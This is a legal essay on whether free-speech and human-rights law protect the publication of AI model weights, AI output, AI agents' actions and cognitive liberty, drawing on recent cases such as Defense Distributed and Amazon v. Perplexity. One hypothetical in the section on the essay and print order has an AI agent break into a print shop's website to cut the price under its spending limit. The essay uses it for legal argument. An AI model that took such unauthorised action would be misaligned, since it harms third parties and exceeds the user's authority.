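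The argument that publishing weights is protected speech is more direct under European law, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to impart "information and ideas". Zuzanna Warso, in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), argues that models "encapsulate and communicate ideas" and that limits on sharing them interfere with researchers' freedom of expression. She compares publishing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a biology laboratory, which she thinks should not be banned just because some readers might make something dangerous. In her view, governments may still restrict models, but they need concrete evidence of the risk to show that a restriction is proportionate. Courts would then mainly have to decide how dangerous a given model is, a question American courts would not reach if they decided that weights are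 not speech.

### The case against protection

Rozenshtein's article replied to the civil-society letter ten days after the letter was published. He argues that code is speech only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but he places weights well towards the functional end because people distribute them mainly so that computers can run the model.

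He also thinks that weights are useless for communicating with other people. He illustrates this by printing the source code of a toy model next to a list of its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software.

Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights might be scientific data. Like weights, the raw output of a seismograph is unreadable, yet a ban on publishing earthquake measurements would look like censorship of science. He grants that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, but replies that people mainly use them to make a computer do something, not as a description of some underlying reality. That is true of popular chat models, but less true of a model that a scientist publishes for colleagues to study.

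In another article, which Paradis quotes, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield argue that weights are almost never any human's expression because an automated process produces them: "No human writes them". This argument is not conclusive, because courts readily treat photographs as expression even though photographers don't draw them. But a photographer can usually look at a picture and decide whether it shows what they intended, while a developer has to run a model to learn what it will output about a subject.

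Others have reached the same conclusion. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, describe weights as "predominantly functional" and argue that distributing them is conduct. They treat a model's output separately, as something listeners may have a right to receive. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which is almost the reverse of Paradis's position. Both sides accept that an AI system has expressive and functional parts but disagree about which parts are expressive.

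The underlying objection is Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, which long predates language models. Kerr asked readers to imagine the designer of a new padlock who wants to explain how it works. A book could describe the lock, but the best explanation would be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning about source code, the padlock would then count as speech because it conveys how padlocks work.

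Kerr concluded that an object or act does not count as speech merely because people can learn about it from the thing itself. By that standard, everything would be speech. Robbing a bank would count because it is the most instructive way to show someone how to rob a bank, and kicking someone in the shins would count because it clearly shows them what a kick in the shins is.

His objection defeats one common argument for protecting weights, that publishing them shows others how the model works. It has less force against CDT's argument, because people can learn about other subjects from a language model, such as the French Revolution, whereas they can learn only about padlocks from a padlock. But users learn about those subjects from the model's output, so a defender of controls can reply that the output is the speech and the weights are the machine that produces it.

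Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. One applies where a limit on sharing weights stops people from using a model at all. The government could not justify banning the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is unreadable, and people may have a similar right to use models. Rozenshtein thinks this exception would seldom help publishers of weights, because most people use hosted models and do not need the file. This reasoning is weaker where people lack access to hosted models.

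The other exception is for someone who posts a model's weights to protest AI regulation, as O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the war. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government would win if its rule passed the *O'Brien* test. Rozenshtein supports open models as a matter of policy, and he argues only that the Constitution does not generally require governments to allow them.

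### *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*

The most relevant recent decision concerns files for making guns with a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including those for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing them for people in the state. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives instead.

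That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files by any means, including the internet, to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and other digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a component. A separate clause forbids unlicensed people from printing the guns. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020 but screened out unlicensed people in New Jersey. It challenged the law together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

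On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled unanimously for the state. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts may not assume it does, because all code is functional. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is not covered.

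Krause adopted Kerr's examples of the bank robbery and the kick, and rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to musical scores. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can do things that express nothing. If all code were speech, laws against distributing ransomware would be constitutionally suspect, as would some claims against manufacturers whose products run on defective software.

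The company had argued that its files were protected because they were information. Blackman, one of its lawyers, had earlier argued in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) that the First Amendment protects data. The argument relies on the Supreme Court's remark in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and distributing information is speech. *Sorrell* concerned a law restricting the sale of pharmacies' data on what doctors prescribe. Krause replied that the remark did not decide *Sorrell*. The Court had assumed that the data might be a mere commodity, and struck down the law because it discriminated between viewpoints and the state wanted to suppress drug companies' marketing.

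She found a closer comparison in a Ninth Circuit case about a guide to mushrooms. The judges contrasted the book, which they considered pure thought and expression, with an aeronautical chart, a technical tool like a compass. A pilot relies on the chart and does not engage with it as an argument. Supporters of AI controls can say the same about someone who runs a downloaded model. They can add that this person cannot read the model's weights the way a pilot reads a chart.

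Krause then listed what a court should examine:

1. The technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through it and who is meant to receive the communication, whether a person or a machine.
4. What purpose it serves, which may be to perform a function, express an idea, or both.
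5. What it communicates, if anything.

The court did not rank these factors or apply them to the gun files, because the company's complaint gave too few details. The company listed file types but did not identify which files the law prohibited. A text file about firearms legislation could not program a printer, and "files concerning" the Liberator might have been printing instructions or a history of the pistol. The company also claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", without explaining what any of them expressed. The trial judge had told the company what was missing and offered it a chance to add the details, but it declined.

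The Third Circuit therefore did not decide that printable-gun files are unprotected, and it did not reach the questions of whether the law was a prior restraint or content-based. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, since it confirmed that the First Amendment can apply. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal comment, emphasises instead that the decision creates a new obstacle. Both descriptions are fair, because a publisher can still win but needs evidence that its code is expressive before a court will consider whether the government has a good reason for its rule.

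The decision also weakens Paradis's distinction between algorithms and data. Defense Distributed said in its complaint that its files "do not self-execute" and are "mere information stores". The same is true of weights, which need a computer and software to run them, just as the gun files need a printer and other software. Krause acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into source code or object code, but the company still had to show what its files expressed, even though it called them information.

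### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores (2026) pose two questions in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The first is whether New Jersey's federal court could keep the lawsuit, part of which began in Texas, after another appeals court had ruled that the transfer to New Jersey was unlawful. The second is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or covers such code only when there are further signs of expression.

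Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that source code is speech, then considers its function when deciding whether the restriction is justified. The Third Circuit requires the publisher to address function before the First Amendment applies at all. Blackman and Flores point out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, but courts still ask under what conditions the government may punish them. They also object that a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology would need something like an expert report just to begin a lawsuit.

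That last complaint is reasonable, but the phrase "communicative computer code" assumes what the parties dispute. Krause agrees that code is covered when it communicates ideas, and her test is meant to determine whether it does. The disagreement with *Junger* is clearest for source code, which the Sixth Circuit automatically treats as covered. The company's refusal to add details to its complaint may also make the justices less likely to take the case, although Blackman and Flores insist that more details would not have removed the conflict between the courts.

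According to Blackman and Flores, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the new five-factor test two weeks after the ruling and denied temporary relief to CTRLPew, a Florida company that distributes files for printable guns, because its filings lacked the necessary facts. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported that California's attorney general had sued the company earlier that month.

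As of 2 December, the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, showed no decision on whether to take the case. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to look at the petition more closely. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November.

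If the Supreme Court refused the case, the Third Circuit's test would bind only courts in that circuit. Many AI developers are based in California, where the withdrawal of the *Bernstein* opinion left no binding appeals court decision on the point. If the Court took the case and endorsed *Junger*, publishers of weights would be better off, but they would still have to explain why a rule about source code should apply to numbers that nobody wrote.

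### A student's model and a company's model

Suppose a doctoral student trains a model with a few million weights to add numbers, and posts it with a paper explaining how it learned to carry digits. A company posts the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, for anyone to use. A law bars both from publishing without permission, and both sue in New Jersey.

Neither has an advantage in technical nature, because each file is a long list of numbers and resembles object code more than source code. The student has also published the training code, which people can read, but this does not help much because the law does not restrict training code.

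The student's readers don't need the model to do arithmetic; they load it into analysis software and switch off parts of it to see whether it can still carry a digit. Most people who download the company's model want it to write software or answer questions. Some researchers will study its internals too, and the company could collect statements from them, as Bernstein did from cryptographers, but New Jersey would reply that they are a small minority of users.

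The student is communicating with other researchers, who learn something about the student's work even though a computer has to process the file. The company sends its file to developers who install it on their machines, and the model's eventual users read text that no one at the company wrote. Paradis would say that those users are seeing the results of the company's editorial choices. That argument would be more convincing for a model built to present a particular outlook than for one that its maker advertises as good at everything.

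The two publishers also have different purposes. The student wants colleagues to check the paper, while the company wants people to use its product and may also want to weaken its competitors by giving away something they charge for. Krause's test allows for mixed purposes, so the company could say that it is also contributing to science. Publishing a detailed technical report with the weights would make that claim more believable.

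The hardest question, even for the student, is what the files communicate. The paper claims that a network can discover a certain method of addition, and readers can use the weights to verify this. Kerr might object that the weights only provide information about themselves. The student can answer that they are evidence for a claim about how networks learn. But when a virologist sends colleagues a sample of a new virus along with a paper on it, the sample is also evidence for a claim, and few people would call the virus speech. The student would do better to compare the weights to a table of measurements. The company would struggle to identify any particular idea that its file communicates. It may have published principles for how its model should behave, but people learn those by reading the principles, not from the weights.

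The student would probably establish coverage and the company probably would not, although a judge could weigh the factors differently. Because Krause focuses on the particular use that a law restricts, the same file could be covered when a researcher posts it to support a paper but not when a company posts it as a product. That would be difficult for websites that host thousands of models without knowing why each was uploaded.

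The student is also an unlikely plaintiff, because controls on frontier models usually apply above some threshold of computing power or capability, and a model that adds numbers would be exempt. The companies that such controls do affect have weaker claims. A stronger challenger would be an academic who has modified a large open-weight model for an experiment and needs to publish the new weights so that others can repeat it. Even if those weights were covered as speech, the government could still try to justify the rule.

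### Whether interpretability research makes weights readable

Rozenshtein's claim that nobody can understand weights without running the model or analysing it was hard to dispute in 2024. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have since made progress. Much of their work concerns neurons, the small units that make up a model. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the model's weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number.

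In late 2026, some researchers reported that many individual neurons can be understood. They and many others had thought that a single neuron usually mixes unrelated concepts.

These findings only partly weaken the premise that weights are unreadable. Researchers find out what a neuron does by examining the model with software, not by reading a list of numbers, and Rozenshtein had already allowed that "sophisticated computational analysis" might reveal something. Researchers can also know what individual neurons do without understanding how billions of weights produce an answer.

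The findings are more useful as evidence of how specialists use weights. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covers even object code because programmers could learn from it, and Krause's factors include how people interact with a file and what it communicates. A researcher could now tell a court that colleagues routinely study published weights and discover specific, describable things in them, which would make a much better complaint than the one Defense Distributed filed.

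But people can understand something without its being speech. Biologists can often say what a gene does, and nobody infers that the gene is a message from its owner. When researchers discover that a neuron responds to legal citations, they have found a fact about the model that the developer probably never intended. Kerr's objection also applies, because a padlock does not become speech when someone works out its mechanism. The findings also do not affect Rozenshtein's main argument that most people who download weights want to run them.

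Better interpretability could also help publishers. If developers can locate the information a model stores about a subject, a government could order them to remove it before they publish the weights. Some orders would be easy to defend, such as one limited to the production of nerve agents. But a rule that singles out information by subject looks much more content-based than a limit on computing power, and a publisher who established that free speech protection covers publishing weights could then demand strict scrutiny.

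## The right to receive AI output and to create with AI

Users of a hosted model don't have its code, but a government ban would still deprive them of answers to read and a tool for writing or drawing. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Lemley, Henderson and Volokh are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce, mainly because users have rights to listen and to speak. If they are right, a user could challenge a ban even if courts decided that model weights are not speech.

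### The right to receive information

The Supreme Court has often held that people have a right to receive information as well as to give it. *AI + 1A*, Barthold's (2026) paper for the think tank TechFreedom, lists eight of these decisions. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), an Ohio town had forbidden people to take leaflets from door to door, and the Court ruled that each householder should decide whether to accept one. In *Virginia State Pharmacy Board v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the state had barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, and customers who wanted to know the prices sued and won. Barthold asks how Americans could have a right to receive advertisements, and even a foreign adversary's propaganda, but no right to receive answers from a language model.

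Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to argue that regulating only the developer can restrict what users receive, even if they may read whatever the model still produces. A Los Angeles ordinance had made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even one they had never opened. The Court struck it down because booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. A company that faced a penalty for every harmful answer would likewise make its model refuse many harmless questions. But *Smith* left cities free to punish a bookseller who knew what he was selling, so a law that penalised only providers who knew about a dangerous output and ignored it might avoid the Court's objection.

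A New York bill, S7263, would test this argument. It would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounted to practising law, medicine or certain other professions without a licence. People who cannot afford a lawyer might then be unable to ask a chatbot what a statute means. Barthold thinks the bill would fail strict scrutiny, though he would let a state forbid chatbots to claim falsely that they have a licence. The decision in *Chiles*, which came after his paper, supports his view because the Court refused to regard a counsellor's talk as mere treatment. However, the case concerned a human counsellor talking to her clients, so its reasoning may not extend to chatbots.

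### Paper, cameras and image generators

Barthold also compares language models to printing presses and cameras, which have no rights themselves but which people use to speak. In the 1970s Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used. It exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used per year, so only a few newspapers paid, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983.

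Barthold writes that Minnesota's ink tax was plainly meant to suppress expression, but the Court expressly declined to question the legislature's motives. It objected that the state had singled out the press when it could have taxed newspapers like other businesses. A government could therefore defend an AI rule more easily if the rule applied to all software. A rule for language models alone looks more like the ink tax. The comparison is imperfect, though, because newspapers use ink only to print, while companies also use language models to keep accounts and control machinery.

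The First Amendment can also protect the act of making something before anyone publishes it. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped a prosecutor from charging the American Civil Liberties Union for openly recording police officers at work. It reasoned that a right to publish recordings would mean little if the state could forbid making them. Someone who drafts an article or a cartoon with a model can make the same argument about drafting.

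xAI, the maker of Grok, has brought a case in which that argument may matter. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bans "nudification" technology, which takes a picture of someone and adds realistic nudity. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the penalty is $500,000 per violation, and xAI calls the law a content-based restriction on speech. A trial judge refused to block it on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court then blocked the law temporarily, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October. The law regulates what a tool can do, so it resembles a rule about cameras. But it covers only one kind of image, which can badly hurt the person shown, and Minnesota has a better reason for it than it would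 have for restricting image generators in general.

### Video games

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. The Court protected video games, which are software, without considering whether anyone could read their object code. Barthold argues that a chatbot also communicates through dialogue and lets users dispute what they read.

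*Brown* does not settle the matter for AI. California had conceded that the First Amendment covers video games, so the Court did not have to decide what makes an interactive program speech. Writers had also composed the games' dialogue, whereas nobody at an AI company composes a chatbot's answers. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, warned against assuming that a new medium is just like older ones. Still, the majority gave games full protection even though players produce sequences of events that no designer foresaw.

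### The user as both speaker and listener

Preston Byrne, a technology lawyer, claims that the user of a language model is "both speaker and listener". A model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text of the conversation so far. Byrne calls this text "entirely user-generated", because the user wrote the questions and the model's earlier answers would not exist without them. He concludes that controlling how people use language models means regulating expressive conduct. He says Congress might regulate self-driving cars or industrial robots, but it probably cannot control language models in the hands of ordinary people.

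With most hosted models, the user's prompt is only part of the input. The context window also contains the provider's system prompt and any web pages the model has looked up. The answer also depends on the weights, which the user did not produce. Someone who types "explain the French Revolution" has asked a question but has not written the explanation.

Byrne's claim is more convincing when the user contributes more. A novelist who supplies the plot, rejects four versions of a chapter and rewrites the fifth is plainly speaking through the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* discusses whether courts could borrow a test from copyright law, which requires a human author. That test would be too strict for free speech, because the First Amendment protects handing out photocopies of someone else's pamphlet even though the person doing so has no copyright in it. A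 user who publishes a model's text as their own opinion is also speaking, however little of it they wrote, as politicians are when they read out speeches written by their staff.

A rule that protected only human writing would also be hard to apply. An article in Lawfare points out that readers usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a text, so courts would need a way to classify texts written partly by each and a default rule for texts of unknown origin.

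In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the AI commentator Zvi replies to Byrne that governments already regulate many things that are as much speech as an AI model is. He also predicts that if the Supreme Court ruled out every control on use, the government would stop developers from training advanced models or stop most people from accessing them. This political forecast does not show that Byrne is wrong about the law, but it gives users a reason to prefer a limited right, since a ban on using models to break into computers would restrict them much less than losing the models.

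Zvi also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asks whether anyone outside the AI companies could bring such a lawsuit. The pharmacy case, in which customers sued, is an encouraging precedent. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court said that listeners can sue only if they have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A subscriber who had lost access to a particular model could probably show a connection, but the government would deny that there was a speaker.

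### Whether output needs a speaker

In the pharmacy case, the Supreme Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to receive information as completing someone else's right to speak, but he cites other passages that treat access to information as valuable in itself. At a panel in Washington in September 2026, he pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle may have no First Amendment rights (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

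The Aristotle example shows only that the speaker need not have constitutional rights, since Aristotle was still a speaker who meant something by what he wrote. The Court has given less protection to people who want to learn from something other than a speaker. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), Louis Zemel wanted to see conditions in Cuba for himself, but the State Department would not approve his passport for the trip. The Court rejected his First Amendment claim, remarking that ingenious argument could dress up almost any restriction on action "in the garb of decreased data flow". A government could argue that using a language model is more like visiting Cuba than reading Aristotle, because people can learn a great deal from the model although nobody is addressing them.

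Salib (2024), one of the law professors who argued that no human writes a model's weights, also argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text, because the model is not a person and its developers do not know what it will say. He would still give output some protection, comparable to what courts give when they review rules about listening or loudspeakers. In 1949, for example, the Supreme Court let Trenton, New Jersey, ban loud sound trucks from its streets, even though speakers used them to reach the public.

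If AI output were fully protected speech, a safety law that forbade models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus would face strict scrutiny, because it would restrict content. Salib's approach would make the law easier to defend. But the comparison with loudspeakers fits such a law poorly, because Trenton's ban applied regardless of what the speaker said. A city that banned loudspeakers only for criticism of the mayor would have lost. The same danger exists with chatbots, since a government that controlled their answers on political subjects could influence what millions of people believe. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the September panel that much of what AI developers do is not expressive, but she thought this kind of control was probably the largest First Amendment danger.

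Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media companies. She imagined a company that used a language model to decide which posts were hateful and remove them, and asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice". She did not answer the question, and her separate opinion does not bind other courts. Her opinion also concerned a company's right to edit, not a reader's right to receive AI output.

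Barthold replies that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, though he did not know exactly where his paint would land, and large libraries, though nobody knows every opinion in them. But Pollock, like a photographer, could check the result before showing it, and people wrote all the books in the library. Barthold's stronger point is that judges would struggle to decide how much human choice is enough for protection. Courts do not ask, for example, whether a newspaper editor made an expressive choice when running an article as a favour to a friend.

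Users have a more direct claim under Article 19 of the Covenant, which explicitly includes the right to receive information. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, examines AI output under that right.

### *Garcia* and later cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American case to directly address whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. A teenager had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the case go ahead. She wrote that the company had compared its chatbot to other protected media without explaining how they were alike, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech.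 Courthouse News reported her as finding that the company's models "are not speech", but Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she added the qualifier "at this stage".

The Free Speech Center reports that Conway also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". That right seems to depend on the output being speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law-review article, argues that Conway gave too much priority to the question of who is speaking. EFF likewise contends that people may have a right to receive speech even when the speaker has no right to say it, though it accepts that governments can regulate chatbots.

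The parties settled before any court gave a definite answer, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Conway's order does not bind other courts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him. The judge applied the usual defamation rules, including one that the Supreme Court created to protect speech about public figures, but did not decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

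Judges will have more opportunities to decide whether AI output is protected speech. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one of them, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Developers will not be immune even if they persuade courts that AI output is speech. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) expects the existing exceptions for libel and other unprotected speech to apply to AI output.

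### When an agent acts

Supporters of users' rights are less certain about AI agents, which can run programs, buy plane tickets or test a company's network for weaknesses. At the September panel, Barthold said that things get "quite complicated" with agents. Kate Ruane of CDT called it an open question whether, and how, the First Amendment applies when an agent buys the wrong airline ticket.

Existing law suggests a distinction between the information a model gives a person and the actions it takes on other people's property. Suppose a model writes a program that searches a server for security flaws. If it shows the program to the user, the user can read it and learn from it. If it runs the program against someone else's server, it sends commands to a machine, and the Second Circuit said in *Corley* that such commands are never protected communication. The model's report on the flaws is also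 information for a reader, but a right to read the report does not include a right to obtain it by breaking in, just as a journalist may not burgle an office to find a story.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) concerned who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser whose assistant enters users' Amazon accounts and buys things at their direction. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March a trial judge granted an injunction under the federal hacking statute, even though the users had given permission (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August, holding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing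 Amazon*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision interprets a hacking statute, not the First Amendment, and ZwillGen notes that a developer could still be responsible on other facts. But its reasoning is close to Byrne's description of a user who acts through a model. Under that reasoning, users themselves may be liable, as Techdirt warned in the headline of *Ninth Circuit* (2026): "Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might."

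Some of an agent's actions are a form of speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of someone who tells an agent to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and lets it choose the targets, write the posts and decide where to publish them. A state then bans autonomous AI electioneering. The user chose the goal, much as a donor does when hiring a campaign consultant, although the consultant would have speech rights too. Voters could also claim a right to read the posts. A court might well treat the ban as a restriction on political speech. The state would have a better chance of defending a limit on how many accounts one agent may run, regardless of what it posts.

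### An essay and a print order

Suppose Ana opposes a new road through her town. She asks a hosted model for traffic figures, tells it her argument and edits the essay it drafts. Then she tells it to order 500 copies from a print shop and pay with her card, up to $200.

When Ana asks for the figures, she relies on the right to receive information. The essay is her own speech once she edits it and decides to publish it, even if the model wrote most of the sentences. A law that forbade models to write about road projects would be content-based, and the government would almost certainly lose in court.

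The print order is a purchase, so it could fall under a law requiring a person to confirm any payment over $100 that an agent makes, whether for essays or running shoes. Ana would have to press a button, and a court would probably uphold the law even under intermediate scrutiny. If the law required confirmation only for political printing, it would resemble Minnesota's tax on ink and paper, and the state would need a much better reason for it.

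Suppose the shop charges $230, and the agent breaks into its website and lowers the price to stay within the limit. The First Amendment does not protect the break-in, even though the agent did it to get the essay printed. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ana may be the person who accessed the shop's computers. But the hacking statute punishes intentional access, and she neither asked for a break-in nor expected one. The agent is not a person, and its provider could argue, as Perplexity did, that it accessed nothing itself. Nobody might be liable under that statute. A legislature could require providers to prevent such break-ins without restricting anything Ana wanted to read or write.

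An order that took the whole model offline would be harder to justify. The government might be worried only about break-ins, but Ana would also lose her research and drafting tool. She could argue that the government should have stopped the model only from acting on other people's websites. Under intermediate scrutiny, a milder alternative would not by itself win her case, and the government would probably point out that she could still write her essay with another model.

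## Cognitive liberty and the private use of AI

Ana could rely on free speech because she wanted to publish her essay, but many people use AI to think something through and never show anyone the result. They can claim a right to receive information, but that claim may fail if courts decide that a model's output has no speaker. Cognitive liberty would protect their thinking whether or not the output has a speaker.

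### From drug laws to neurotechnology

Cognitive liberty began as an argument against drug prohibition. In 2000 Richard Glen Boire, the founder of the Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics, wrote what In These Times' *Give Me Cognitive Liberty* describes as a manifesto for the group. In *On Cognitive Liberty*, Boire compared the list of hallucinogens that the United States banned in 1970 with the Catholic Church's index of forbidden books, abandoned four years earlier. He thought that drug laws targeted states of mind, just as censors had targeted the ideas in books rather than the ink.

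Boire could cite a 1984 federal appeals court decision about a man awaiting trial whose jailers had given him an antipsychotic drug against his will. The court reasoned that protecting the communication of ideas "implies protection of the capacity to produce ideas". But the man wanted to refuse a drug, and a right to refuse something does not automatically include a right to obtain it. Boire wanted people to be free to take drugs, and he asked what rights they would have both to use new technologies and to avoid them. The case supports only a right to avoid them.

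Sententia defined cognitive liberty as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and ..." (quoted in Ienca 2021, *On Neurorights*). In *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004), she applied the idea to technologies for improving human cognition and hoped it would encourage their development. She also warned, in *NeuroethicsShield*, that these technologies could violate people's "brain privacy".

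Legal scholars then made the right to use such technologies more explicit. Blitz (2010), in *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind*, asks whether American officials may restrict the devices and medicines that people use to concentrate better or overcome shyness. He argues that the Constitution leaves the power to reshape one's thinking with the individual. In 2013 the jurist Jan Christoph Bublitz defined cognitive liberty as a right to alter one's mental states "with the help of neurotools", or to refuse to do so (quoted by Bestgen in *Neurolaw*).

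Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, wrote the best-known book on cognitive liberty, *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). In an interview about the book, Farahany and Grimm (2024) discuss her definition of the term, a right "both to access and change our brains" and to be safe from others doing so. Her examples of changing one's brain include drinking a glass of wine and going to law school. A conversation with an AI model affects the brain about as directly as a law lecture does, so the definition is broad enough to cover AI. It implies some right to use technologies that change the brain, but not a right to every such technology, and governments regulate both of her examples by taxing wine and licensing law schools.

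### The argument for AI

Someone who wanted to extend cognitive liberty to AI could argue in four steps:

1. The law protects thought.
2. Some tools are part of a person's thinking.
3. A personal AI model can be such a tool.
4. A government that restricts the model therefore restricts thought.

The first step is safer in human-rights law, which explicitly names freedom of thought, than in American law. The US Supreme Court has often praised freedom of thought, but *Cognitive Compelling Interests* (Lawrence, 2025) points out that American courts have no explicit doctrine that directly protects it, because judges long assumed that no government could reach inside a mind. In 1952, when passengers objected to radio broadcasts they could not avoid hearing on Washington's streetcars, the Court refused to recognise any interference with their freedom of thought. Protecting a tool for thinking would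 therefore require a considerable extension of American law.

The second step comes from "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined two people going to a museum. Inga remembers where it is. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook where he writes down everything he learns. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does the same job for Otto as biological memory does for Inga. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, and that his mind extends beyond his brain.

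They did not think this was true of every useful object. Otto's notebook has four features that make it like a memory:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and that is why it is in the notebook.

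Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth was necessary.

The standard objection to treating AI systems as part of the user's mind is that this confuses what helps a person think with what the thinking consists of. Coffee also improves thinking, but nobody believes it is part of the mind. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that AI systems can come to form part of their users' cognition, and that anyone who disagrees must either identify something such a system still lacks or reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. Many philosophers do reject functionalism, so this is a weak reply to the objection.

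A judge could accept a weaker version of the argument without deciding where the mind ends. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for its user's thinking, systematically disrupting "an active reasoning environment" requires a justification proportionate to the loss. That is plausible, but it gives users much less than the original argument. Human-rights law already requires restrictions on receiving information to be proportionate, so the weaker version mostly gives judges a reason to take the user's loss more seriously.

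### Otto with a language model

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an open-weight model that runs on his laptop and can search the notes he has typed in. His neighbour, who has the same illness, uses a hosted model for the same purpose.

| Feature | Model on Otto's own device | Neighbour's hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant presence | Yes, while the laptop works | Only while the provider keeps offering the model and the account stays open |
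| Easy access | Yes | Yes, with an internet connection |
| Automatic acceptance | Depends on Otto, and often unwise | Depends on the neighbour, and riskier because the provider can change the model unannounced |
| Earlier acceptance | True of his notes, not of what the model learned in training | The same |

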